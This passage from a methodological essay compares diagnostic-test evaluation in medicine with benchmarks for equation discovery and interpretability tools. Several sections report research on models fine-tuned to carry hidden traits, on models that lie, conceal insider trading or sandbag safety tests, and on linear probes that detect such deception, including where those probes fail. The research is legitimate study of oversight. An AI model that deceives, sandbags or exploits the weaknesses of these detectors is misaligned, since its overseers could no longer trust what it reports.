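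In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, lead author Keyon Vafa said the team was asking whether such models had so far got from predictions to an understanding of the world, not whether they ever could.

### Replies from 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed. They first looked at how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. To an untrained transformer, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a position from its token had an R² of 0.86, which is too inaccurate for calculating distances reliably.

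Rounding positions into bins also made the force much harder to see than the path, even though the simulated orbits had no noise. Each bin is about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). From one week to the next, the Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly movement by about one bin. For a planet ten times as far from the Sun, the change is about a hundredth of a bin. Half of the sequences used weekly positions, and the other half used six-monthly ones. At six-month intervals, the distant planet's change is about seven bins, but the Earth covers half its orbit between positions.

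Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates from a simpler set of simulated orbits, each with one planet and the same star. They varied only how many past positions the transformer could use, and measured how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
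| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the transformer apparently fits an ellipse to the path and continues it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it computes something very close to the force. It can hardly predict the next position otherwise, because that position is roughly the current one plus the last movement plus a correction proportional to the acceleration. Limiting the history is thus another built-in assumption. It reflects the fact that in Newtonian mechanics the future depends only on the present position and velocity, but it does not specify the law of gravity.

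The transformers with a longer history also predicted more accurately, so a researcher who chose a network by accuracy would have picked one that represents ellipses more precisely than forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extract a formula from any of the networks and that their technique requires knowing in advance which quantities to look for.

In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several models of the world can predict equally well when the training tasks are too uniform. Kepler's ellipses work for one planet orbiting one star but fail for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply. Clean orbits therefore make positions easy to predict but do not make the force law easy to identify, just as an aggressive tumour was not always easy to detect with the antigen test.

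*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Its network, trained on simulated orbits, yielded Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and frequency, with an exponent of −1.4991 instead of the exact −1.5. The match is impressively precise, but the frequency of a repeating orbit is easy to read from the orbit, and the researchers were checking for a relation they already knew.

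### Data, design or extraction

The successful and unsuccessful studies of gravity differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to identify the cause.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One real solar system, every half hour | 10 million simulated systems, weekly or six-monthly, rounded |
| What the network predicts in training | Acceleration | Next position |
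| Newton's second and third laws | Built in | Not built in |
| Source of the forces for PySR | The network's internal force function | Predictions after brief training on known forces |
| Operations allowed in formulas | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, multiplication, inverse, sine, cosine, exponential |
| Result | Newton's law | Five different wrong formulas |

The evidence is strongest for the network's design. Cranmer and colleagues went from no recoveries to eight out of eight by changing only the design, and Liu and colleagues made the force much easier to read from a transformer by giving it a shorter history. Vafa and colleagues also call the assumptions that Lemos's team built in a promising way to improve such models.

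The formula search is probably not the main problem, since PySR succeeded with the oracle's forces even when it could use sines and exponentials. However, the oracle doesn't test the brief training on known forces, which might fail to reveal something the transformer had learned. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, take the orbit study as evidence that such models often fail to learn the real mechanism, not that researchers have trouble interpreting them. The results of Liu and colleagues only partly support this, because their long-history transformers had learned a definite structure, but not the one the earlier team was looking for.

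Only differences in the clarity of the data count as case mix, and these have some effect. One example is the trouble with electric charges. Another is a simpler experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which a marker moves along a line with two to five positions. The networks see only the moves, and the probe measures whether they generalise according to the marker's position. All of them did well with two positions and worse as the number grew, so a test with only two positions would have overstated how well they generalise. These results don't show how much of the contrast between the two orbit studies comes from the data.

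### An experiment to separate the three

To separate the three explanations, researchers could vary the data, the network and the extraction step, testing every combination. For example, they could simulate the same 50 force laws under clear conditions, where the network receives exact positions at short intervals, and under unclear conditions, with measurement noise, longer intervals or an unseen body. The laws should include unfamiliar ones, such as a force proportional to 1/r^1.5, and some that break the assumptions built into the graph network.

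They would train a graph network and a transformer on each version, with the same inputs and target. They would also train versions of the graph network that each lack one assumption, such as equal and opposite forces, to find out which assumptions matter. A transformer has no messages between bodies, so the comparison needs an extraction method that works for both, such as brief training on the same number of known forces. Reading the graph network's messages as well would show how much the extraction method matters. An oracle with the true masses and positions would show whether PySR can find the law at all from such forces.

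*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses parts of this design. It compares models of planetary motion with the encoding of positions held fixed, training each model on 25 known forces per orbit and testing it on 424 others. A full version would also vary the clarity of the data and finish by searching for a formula.

Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are invented):

| Recovery rate | Clear data | Unclear data |
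|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 90% | 50% |
| Transformer | 10% | 5% |

Case mix would change the graph network's score by 40 points, so a developer who tested it only on clear data would badly overestimate its usefulness. It would change the transformer's score by only 5 points, because a method that fails on clear cases already scores too low to drop much further. The 80-point difference between the two networks on clear data would be due to design. Researchers need all four figures, since comparing the graph network on clear data with the transformer on unclear data would show an 85-point gap without indicating its cause.

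## Interpretability tools tested on mechanisms built in by researchers

PySR returned five wrong formulas for the orbit transformer, but we cannot tell from the formulas alone whether the search missed a law or the network never learned one. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, often face this uncertainty. They can avoid it by building a known mechanism into a network and checking whether a tool finds it. The mechanism serves as the reference standard, but it may be much easier to find than anything a network learns in ordinary training.

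### Networks compiled from programs

Training normally sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that instead calculates a transformer's weights from a short program.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers between them, known as MLPs, process each token separately. Programs for Tracr use the same two kinds of step. One program works out what fraction of the letters so far are x:

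1. An MLP layer writes 1 for every x and 0 for every other letter.
2. An attention layer averages these values over the current letter and all earlier ones.

For the input x, a, c, x, the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler translates each step into a block of weights, puts the blocks in order and reserves separate places in the list for each variable. In this example the list has 14 places, and the researchers know what each one means.

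Trained networks are much less tidy than compiled ones, and probably use the same numbers to represent several quantities at once. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled networks will tend to be easier to interpret than real ones, and recommend treating tests on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by squeezing the lists into fewer places. The x-counting network worked essentially as well with 6 places as with 14. A network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly after compression, but its intermediate results no longer matched the original's, apparently because it stored each number's destination differently. Compression made the sorting network more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

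### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers for *InterpBench* and made each one use a circuit they had chosen in advance. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular calculation. The circuits for 85 of the transformers came from Tracr programs.

The training relies on swapping activations, the numbers a component produces as the network processes an input. Suppose the network is processing x, a, c, x, and the researchers replace the activations of the component that marks each x with those from the input a, a, a, x. The marks are now 0, 0, 0, 1, so the program would return 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training penalises the network if it returns anything else. It also penalises the network if swapping the activations of a component outside the circuit changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues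 left out the second penalty, components that should have been irrelevant often affected the result.

The InterpBench networks resemble normally trained networks much more closely than compiled networks do. For the x-counting task, the researchers measured how much the distribution of weights in one layer differed from that in a normally trained network, with 0 meaning no difference. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench network 0.16.

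They then tested five circuit-finding tools on 16 of the networks. Each tool can rank connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. Its score is the area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

One of the tools, ACDC, works through a network's connections and discards those that make little difference to the output. Gupta and colleagues also ran it on the compiled versions of the networks. It scored at least as high on the compiled version in all but five cases for finding the right connections, and in almost all cases for finding the right components. Spectrum bias would produce a difference in this direction.

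The tools' ranking also changed. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, including some compiled networks, had found little difference between ACDC and another tool, subnetwork probing, but ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. This may be partly because InterpBench has more tasks, which makes any difference easier to detect.

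The new networks may also be unusually hard for some tools. Subnetwork probing uses gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every swapping test. A tool could therefore fail on InterpBench because of how its networks were trained, and still work on ordinary ones.

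### The case for built-in answers

Tools can instead be tested on circuits that people have worked out by hand in ordinary networks, but these circuits are an uncertain reference standard. A popular example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Gupta and colleagues checked the published circuit by swapping activations and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. A tool that disagrees with this circuit may therefore be right.

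Built-in circuits remove most of that doubt. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside a circuit had substantial effects when their activations were set to zero instead of swapped. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

A second argument for built-in answers is that they expose bad tools with little effort. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find the circuit in a small network with a single task won't give faithful results on a large language model. As with the cancer test, failure on clear cases is more informative than success. But the argument assumes that whatever made the tool fail is also present in large models, and the tiny gradients may not be. Lindner and colleagues point out that some tools might rely on properties of real networks that compiled ones lack.

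### Language models with a hidden trait

Nobody can compile a full language model from a program, so researchers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to give it an unusual trait. They then test whether a tool can reveal the trait. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this kind of training makes the trait surprisingly easy to discover. They examined 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as bad instructions for baking cakes. Six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats. The method has three steps:

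1. Give the original model and the fine-tuned one the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
2. For each of the five positions, average the difference between the two models.
3. Translate the average difference into words, either by having the model name the tokens closest to it or by adding it to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

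The difference reveals the trait even though the ordinary text is unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference and asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a cake recipe.

To measure how useful these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. Other agents could only question the models. A separate AI system graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic or aim, and higher grades required details.

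| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Traces, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39% | 1% |

These models are the closest counterpart in interpretability to the "sickest of the sick". Almost every training example for the cake model was about cakes, so the model could improve its predictions by always favoring cake-related text. When the researchers removed the shift from the activations, predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions on ordinary text got better in two of the three models they tested. They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting.

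They then made the cases less clear by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data for some of the false facts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent had an average grade above 2.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces weakened partly because the trait itself was weaker. The smallest addition of web text reduced them to the level of an ordinary model, but Llama also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, where most of the loss in trace strength seems to reflect a trait that is harder to detect rather than a weaker one.

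The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot covers many subjects, and it left little or no trace. Models adapted to a specialist field had traces that were weaker than those in narrowly trained models but still partly readable. The 91% is therefore a reasonable forecast for models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, but probably far too high for a trait picked up during broad training. Minder and colleagues warn against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for broadly trained ones, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the trait.

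### Detectors of lies

Safety researchers want to detect when a language model states something it believes to be false. One kind of detector is a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. Researchers train it on activations recorded for statements that follow an instruction to be honest and for statements that follow an instruction to deceive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested it on scenarios in which the model Llama 3.3 70B conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

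This score was too high for a reason unrelated to case mix. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the published code set the alarm threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

The false alarm rate has a different weakness, because researchers usually set the threshold on everyday requests that have nothing to do with deception. These requests are like the very healthy controls in a diagnostic study. An honest answer about insider trading would be a harder case, as patients with inflamed bowels were for the antigen test.

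Several later results were much worse. *Liars' Bench*, a benchmark built by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, includes both lies that models were instructed to tell and lies they had learned through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probe and another type of detector scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two kinds of lie directly. For the instructed lies, they chose trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and gave it one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen to have a hidden trait and deny it. One model assumes the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French but, when asked, says it has no information about the user's gender.

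They tried three detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning. The first was the Apollo probe. The second was their own Did-You-Lie probe, which examines the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and looked for a pattern in how strongly it favoured yes or no. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. All figures are medians.

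| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, instructed lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy fell by 16 to 35 points, compared with about 1 to 5 points for the antibody tests. But researchers had created both kinds of lie, so neither set was a natural mix of cases.

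The area under the curve fell less than the balanced accuracy suggests. The Apollo probe still scored a trained lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore probably came from using a threshold set on everyday requests, which was wrong for these conversations. A better threshold would recover part of the loss, but a user would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to find it.

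Cooney and colleagues also separated the effect of the training from that of the lie's subject by giving unmodified models written instructions to behave like the models with a secret about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, so the type of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 85%, so its lower score on trained lies probably comes from the fine-tuning.

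A fourth detector, a language model that reads the other model's written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained lies. This score is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This is like testing X-rays on patients whose disease had already shown up on an X-ray.

In tests on 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Nobody has yet shown whether this also holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still contribute to a wider audit.

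Another approach splits a model's activations into thousands of features and labels each one automatically. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features with labels about deception failed to flag clear cases of strategic lying in a game. The same approach found patterns that separated three kinds of response to insider-trading prompts: making the trade, identifying it without making it, and doing something else, such as refusing. However, these responses differ in much more than honesty, so the patterns may have had nothing to do with deception.

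### Whether the lies are lies

All these scores depend on researchers having labelled the lies correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers often can't label them correctly. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an aim. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants, and there are several ways to get this wrong.

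Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably doing something similar, and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes in a sensible way.

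A model may also be playing a role. In one benchmark prompt, it plays a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

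Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When Gemini says it is Qwen, it may be honestly mistaken.

Wrong labels can make very different detectors look equally good. Suppose a researcher labels 100 responses as lies, but in 40 of them the model was only acting. One detector flags 90% of the real lies and 10% of the acting, or 58 responses in all. Another flags 30% of the real lies and all of the acting, which also comes to 58. Both have a measured sensitivity of 58%, although the first is three times as good at catching real lies. (These figures are invented.)

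Researchers choose what to train into a model, but fine-tuning directly controls only what the model does, so they still have to find out what it believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of fine-tuned models from earlier studies and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One older model, whose secret was that the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations. Among Cooney and colleagues' own versions, the better of the two Qwen models applied the trained gender in 78% of such situations.

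A model's written reasoning can provide better labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels silent deception as honesty. A detector could then score well by recognising talk about deception, and still fail on a model that deceives without writing about it.

Cooney and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to detect the lie by some other means, so every lie in a trustworthy test set is one that someone has already detected. Medicine has a milder version because a biopsy can confirm a tumour that a blood test missed, whereas no equally independent procedure exists for checking a model's beliefs. Test sets with stronger evidence for their labels may contain a larger share of clear cases.

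Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, but they don't claim that the detectors will fail.

### Falsehoods that nobody built in for a test

Some models produce falsehoods that interpretability researchers did not train them to produce. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these topics but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that they have learned the facts. The main experiments used two Qwen3 models and 90 questions.

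The detectors did fairly well. The simplest method was to show a model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Probes trained on instructed honesty and deception did nearly as well as this method on the smaller Qwen model and somewhat worse on the larger one, so training on obvious cases carried over at least partly to naturally arising ones. Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

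These results are more encouraging than those for the trained lies, but the cases may have been clearer. Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using ten of those for tuning. They also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, because a person could reasonably have labelled them either way. Some medical researchers exclude ambiguous scans in much the same way. The team got qualitatively similar results with other definitions of a truthful answer, so the exact cut-offs probably don't matter much.

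The difference in subject matter may be more important. An outside model can check a statement about Tiananmen Square against public facts, but it can't look up whether a particular model has a secret belief about its user. The censored answers may also be a trained reflex of the kind Smith and colleagues describe, with no intention to mislead. If so, they are good test cases for a detector of known falsehoods, but weak evidence of how well it would detect a model that plans to deceive.

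## Which medical corrections carry over to discovery methods

Medical researchers have developed several ways to stop clear cases from inflating a test's accuracy. Testing in stages, giving results by subgroup and counting inconclusive results would all work for discovery methods with small changes. Consecutive enrolment and an independent reference standard are harder to copy, because researchers have no ready supply of undiscovered laws to test a method on and no quick way to confirm one.

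### Testing in stages

Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, divide the study of a diagnostic test into four phases. Their example is a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that might reveal a poorly working left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Each phase asks a different question:

1. Do patients and healthy people get different results? Researchers at a British hospital compared healthy people with patients who had known heart problems, using whoever was available. The two groups' ranges did not overlap.
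2. Are people with a certain result more likely to have the disease? A Belgian team had data on healthy people and on patients with varying degrees of the disorder. With the cut-off that best separated the severe cases from the healthy people, the test again looked very good.
3. Does the test work among people whom doctors merely suspect of having the disease? British family doctors referred 126 patients with suspected heart failure, and about a third turned out to have the disorder. The test looked much less promising, and the researchers concluded that routine use would be unlikely to improve diagnosis.
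4. Do patients who have the test fare better than similar patients who don't? For tests that look for early disease in people without symptoms, only a randomised trial can answer this.

First-phase studies are quick and cheap, and a failure saves researchers the cost of the later phases. Sackett and Haynes see no harm in positive early results, as long as nobody uses them to make claims about routine practice.

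The four phases of diagnostic test research carry over easily. In the first, researchers would check that a method returns known laws from clean data and gives different results on data with no underlying law. In the second, they would work out how likely a returned formula is to be right. In the third, they would test the method on datasets where scientists suspect a law but don't know what it is. In the fourth, they would randomly assign some laboratories to use the method and see whether those laboratories discover more than the others.

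Most rediscovery tests are incomplete first-phase studies, because they include the equivalent of patients (data with a known law to find) but not of healthy people (data with no law to find). That is fine as a start, but it doesn't justify treating the recovery rate as a forecast for research, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues do. Such a forecast requires a third-phase study.

Sackett and Haynes also warn that researchers who are free to choose a cut-off will choose the one that works best on their own patients, and that the test then does "a little or a lot worse" on the next group. The remedy is to fix the cut-off and repeat the study elsewhere. A Canadian-led team tested a combination of signs for blood clots in the leg at two centres in Canada and one in Italy and got similar results, but still recommended further testing before widespread use. Discovery methods should likewise be tested on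 new problems with their settings fixed, because a good score may reflect tuning. AI Feynman, for example, got its perfect score on the 100 equations its developers had used to tune it.

### Enrolling every eligible case

Consecutive enrolment prevents researchers from picking the patients who suit them. It also gives them the case mix of a particular site, which matters because other clinicians have usually seen the patients before they get there.

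Sackett and Haynes give an example from data on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. Doctors look for tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen and tend to refer the patients who have it.

| | Primary care | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with appendicitis | 14% | 63% |
| Patients with tenderness | 21% | 82% |
| Specificity of tenderness | 89% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio of tenderness | 8 | 1 |

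These figures imply a sensitivity of about 81% in both places. Specificity fell sharply because doctors had sent the false positives to hospital along with the true ones. Sackett and Haynes describe the value of tenderness as "used up" by the time patients reached the wards, where nearly everyone was tender and the sign no longer distinguished one patient from another.

Scientific data is probably filtered in the same way. A scientist with a new table of numbers will usually plot it and try a straight line and a few standard formulas before turning to a discovery program. If one of these works, the scientist doesn't run the program. The program is used on the remaining datasets, which have less obvious laws, or no law but enough of a pattern to suggest one. A program that is good mainly at finding short, familiar formulas could therefore score well on textbook laws and add almost nothing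 in a laboratory.

Benchmark designers do roughly the opposite of consecutive enrolment. The entry criteria for SciLaws-Bench, for instance, exclude every dataset for which nobody has found a formula. Designers could at least state their criteria in advance, list every problem they considered and give the reason for each exclusion. They could also take every equation in a textbook that meets the criteria instead of choosing 100. The resulting sample would represent textbook laws, but not undiscovered ones.

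### Keeping the answer hidden

Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, explain blinding from their own clinical experience. Once they have seen a lump on a CT scan, they can see it on the chest X-ray where they had missed it. Once they know the result of a heart ultrasound, they can hear the murmur. The people interpreting the test must not know the diagnosis, and the people making the diagnosis must not know the test result.

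In equation discovery, the known law can influence the result at several points. Developers can choose settings that suit the target, as Martinek did by basing the maximum formula length on the true law. A language model can reproduce the law from its training data. When a program returns a list of formulas, someone who knows the right one can pick it out, as Cranmer did when grading EmpiricalBench.

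Blinding is one of the easier corrections to copy. One team could prepare the data and keep the laws secret. A second could run the method with settings fixed beforehand and submit a single formula for each dataset. A third could decide which formulas match the laws without knowing which program produced each formula. ERBench already provides much of this blinding by keeping its formulas secret.

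Language models are a harder case because hiding the variable names also hides information that a scientist would legitimately have. A reasonable rule is to give the method exactly the information a user would have in practice. By that rule, the prompt should say which column contains temperatures, but the model's developers should not know how long the formula is. Researchers can then guard against recall by testing the model on laws too new to be in its training data.

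### Results by subgroup

A single accuracy figure does not show how accuracy differs between kinds of patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a pooled analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without them. The measure was presumably the diagnostic odds ratio, since no percentage could differ by that much.

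Subgroups can also mislead, because patients who differ in one respect usually differ in others. In the French smear study, Elie and Coste found a sensitivity of 95% in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer, and 64% in women who tested negative. Accuracy also seemed to vary with smoking, education and European origin. When they put all the factors into one statistical model, these three no longer had an independent effect. They had mattered only because they were linked to the virus, the woman's age and where she was tested.

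Discovery problems have the same complication, because longer formulas tend to contain more variables and more constants. A benchmark that reports recovery by formula length alone can't show which of these makes recovery harder. Researchers could either put all the features into one model, as Elie and Coste did, or vary them one at a time. Doctors can rarely do the second, because they can't control features such as the size of a patient's tumour, but it is easy with simulated data.

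### Reweighting a recovery rate

Results by subgroup also let a user recalculate the overall figure for a different case mix. For example, researchers could sort laws into clear, moderate and faint ones by how plainly they show in the data.

| Kind of law | Recovery rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the user's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Moderate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
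| Faint | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall recovery rate | | 64.5% | 23% |

Each overall figure is the average of the three recovery rates, weighted by the shares:

benchmark: 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 64.5%

field: 0.1 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

The method and its three recovery rates are the same in both. If a developer published only the 64.5% figure, this user would expect nearly three times as many successes as the method would deliver.

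If the user doesn't know the field's mix of faint and clear laws, the results only place the recovery rate between 5% (all faint) and 80% (all clear). Even rough knowledge of the mix narrows this range. If at least half of the laws in the field are faint, the recovery rate can't exceed 42.5%.

Reweighting can't estimate the recovery rate for a kind of case that the benchmark didn't include. Suppose a fifth of the laws in the field depend on a quantity nobody has measured, the benchmark had no such laws, and the other four-fifths have the mix in the table. The method will recover 23% of those four-fifths, which is 18.4% of the total. It may recover none of the remaining fifth or all of it, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 18.4% to 38.4%.

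Small subgroups also make the forecast imprecise. If the benchmark has 200 problems, only 20 are faint, and a recovery rate of 5% means that the method solved one of them. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Because faint laws make up most of the field, the forecast for the field would then range from about 20% to 35%, even if the other two rates were exact. It is therefore better for a benchmark to include plenty of faint laws, report each kind separately and leave the weighting to the user. Its case mix doesn't need to match that of real research.

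All this assumes that a faint law is as hard to recover in the benchmark as in the field. That may be wrong if the benchmark's laws are faint because of noise and the field's are faint because of irrelevant variables, which hurt some programs much more than others. Researchers can't correct for this with a standard discount, because a change of setting doesn't affect every test in the same way.

### Counting inconclusive results

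Lung scans for blood clots show what can happen when researchers leave out unclear results. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a large study in which doctors sorted these scans into four categories. The reference standard was an angiogram (an X-ray of the lung arteries) or, for some patients without a usable angiogram, a year of follow-up.

| Scan result | Patients with a clot | Patients without a clot | Share with a clot |
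|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 102 | 14 | 88% |
| Intermediate | 105 | 217 | 33% |
| Low probability | 39 | 273 | 13% |
| Normal or nearly normal | 5 | 126 | 4% |
| All | 251 | 630 | 28% |

Counting only "high probability" scans as positive, counting the last two categories as negative and dropping the intermediate scans gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, but it excludes more than a third of the patients.

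*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative alternative called "intention to diagnose". An inconclusive result counts as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient doesn't. Under this rule, the scan has a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 63%. The rule made less difference in a pooled analysis of heart scans, where it gave an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling unreadable scans.

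The rule is deliberately harsh. The full table is more useful because it shows that an intermediate scan result hardly changes a patient's initial 28% chance of having a clot, while a normal result makes a clot very unlikely.

Discovery programs also produce inconclusive results. Some runs run out of time, and others return no usable formula, as happened in some of DSR's trials on EmpiricalBench. When the data contain a law, these runs should count as failures, as in medicine.

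The medical rule needs a change for data without a law, because a program that reports finding no law in such data has given the right answer, while a program that crashes has given none. Researchers should record four outcomes separately: the right law, a wrong law, a report that there is no law, and no result. They could also have the program grade its confidence in each formula, and then publish the share of correct formulas at each grade, as in the last column of the table above.

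### Why tests need data with no simple law

Someone who receives a formula from a discovery method wants to know how likely it is to be the true law. That depends on four quantities:

- p is the share of systems under study that have a simple law.
- r is the share of those systems for which the method returns the right law.
- w is the share of those systems for which it returns a wrong one.
- f is the share of systems without a simple law for which it returns a formula anyway.

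Of all the systems under study, a share p × r yield a right law. Formulas of any kind come from a share p × (r + w) of systems that have a law and a share (1 − p) × f of systems that don't. The probability that a returned formula is right is therefore

trust = p × r / [p × (r + w) + (1 − p) × f].

This is the formula for positive predictive value with an extra term, w, for wrong laws.

Suppose half of 1,000 systems have a simple law. A careful method with r = 0.9, w = 0.05 and f = 0.05 returns 450 right laws, 25 wrong ones and 25 formulas for systems that have no simple law, so trust is 450 out of 500, or 90%. A less careful method with r = 0.3, w = 0.4 and f = 0.5 returns 150 right laws, 200 wrong ones and 250 formulas for systems that have no simple law, so trust is 150 out of 600, or 25%.

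An ordinary rediscovery test can measure r but not f. It can also measure w if the researchers report wrong answers separately from missing ones. Suppose a test has shown that the recovery rate, r, is 0.9 and w is 0.05, and half of the systems have a law. If f is 0, trust is 95%. If f is 1, so that the method returns a law for every system that has none, trust is 46%. When only one system in ten has a law, trust ranges from 95% if f is 0 to 9% if f is 1.

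Trust also depends on p, which benchmarks can't measure. For the careful method, trust falls from 90% to 64% if one system in ten has a law, and to 26% if one in 50 does. It makes sense to publish r, w and f and let scientists use their own guess at p.

Lawless data can be too easy to recognize, which makes them a poor test. A researcher could take a real dataset and shuffle the results column, so that it is unrelated to the other columns. These datasets would be the "wellest of the well", because most methods that guard against overfitting should detect that nothing fits. Harder cases would have a pattern but no short formula, such as a smooth curve drawn at random or the combined effect of hundreds of unrelated influences. They would serve the same purpose as patients with inflamed bowels did in evaluating the cancer test.

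Even 60 lawless datasets would be informative. If a method returns no formula for any of them, researchers can be 95% confident that f is below about 5% for data of that kind. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as a simple law.

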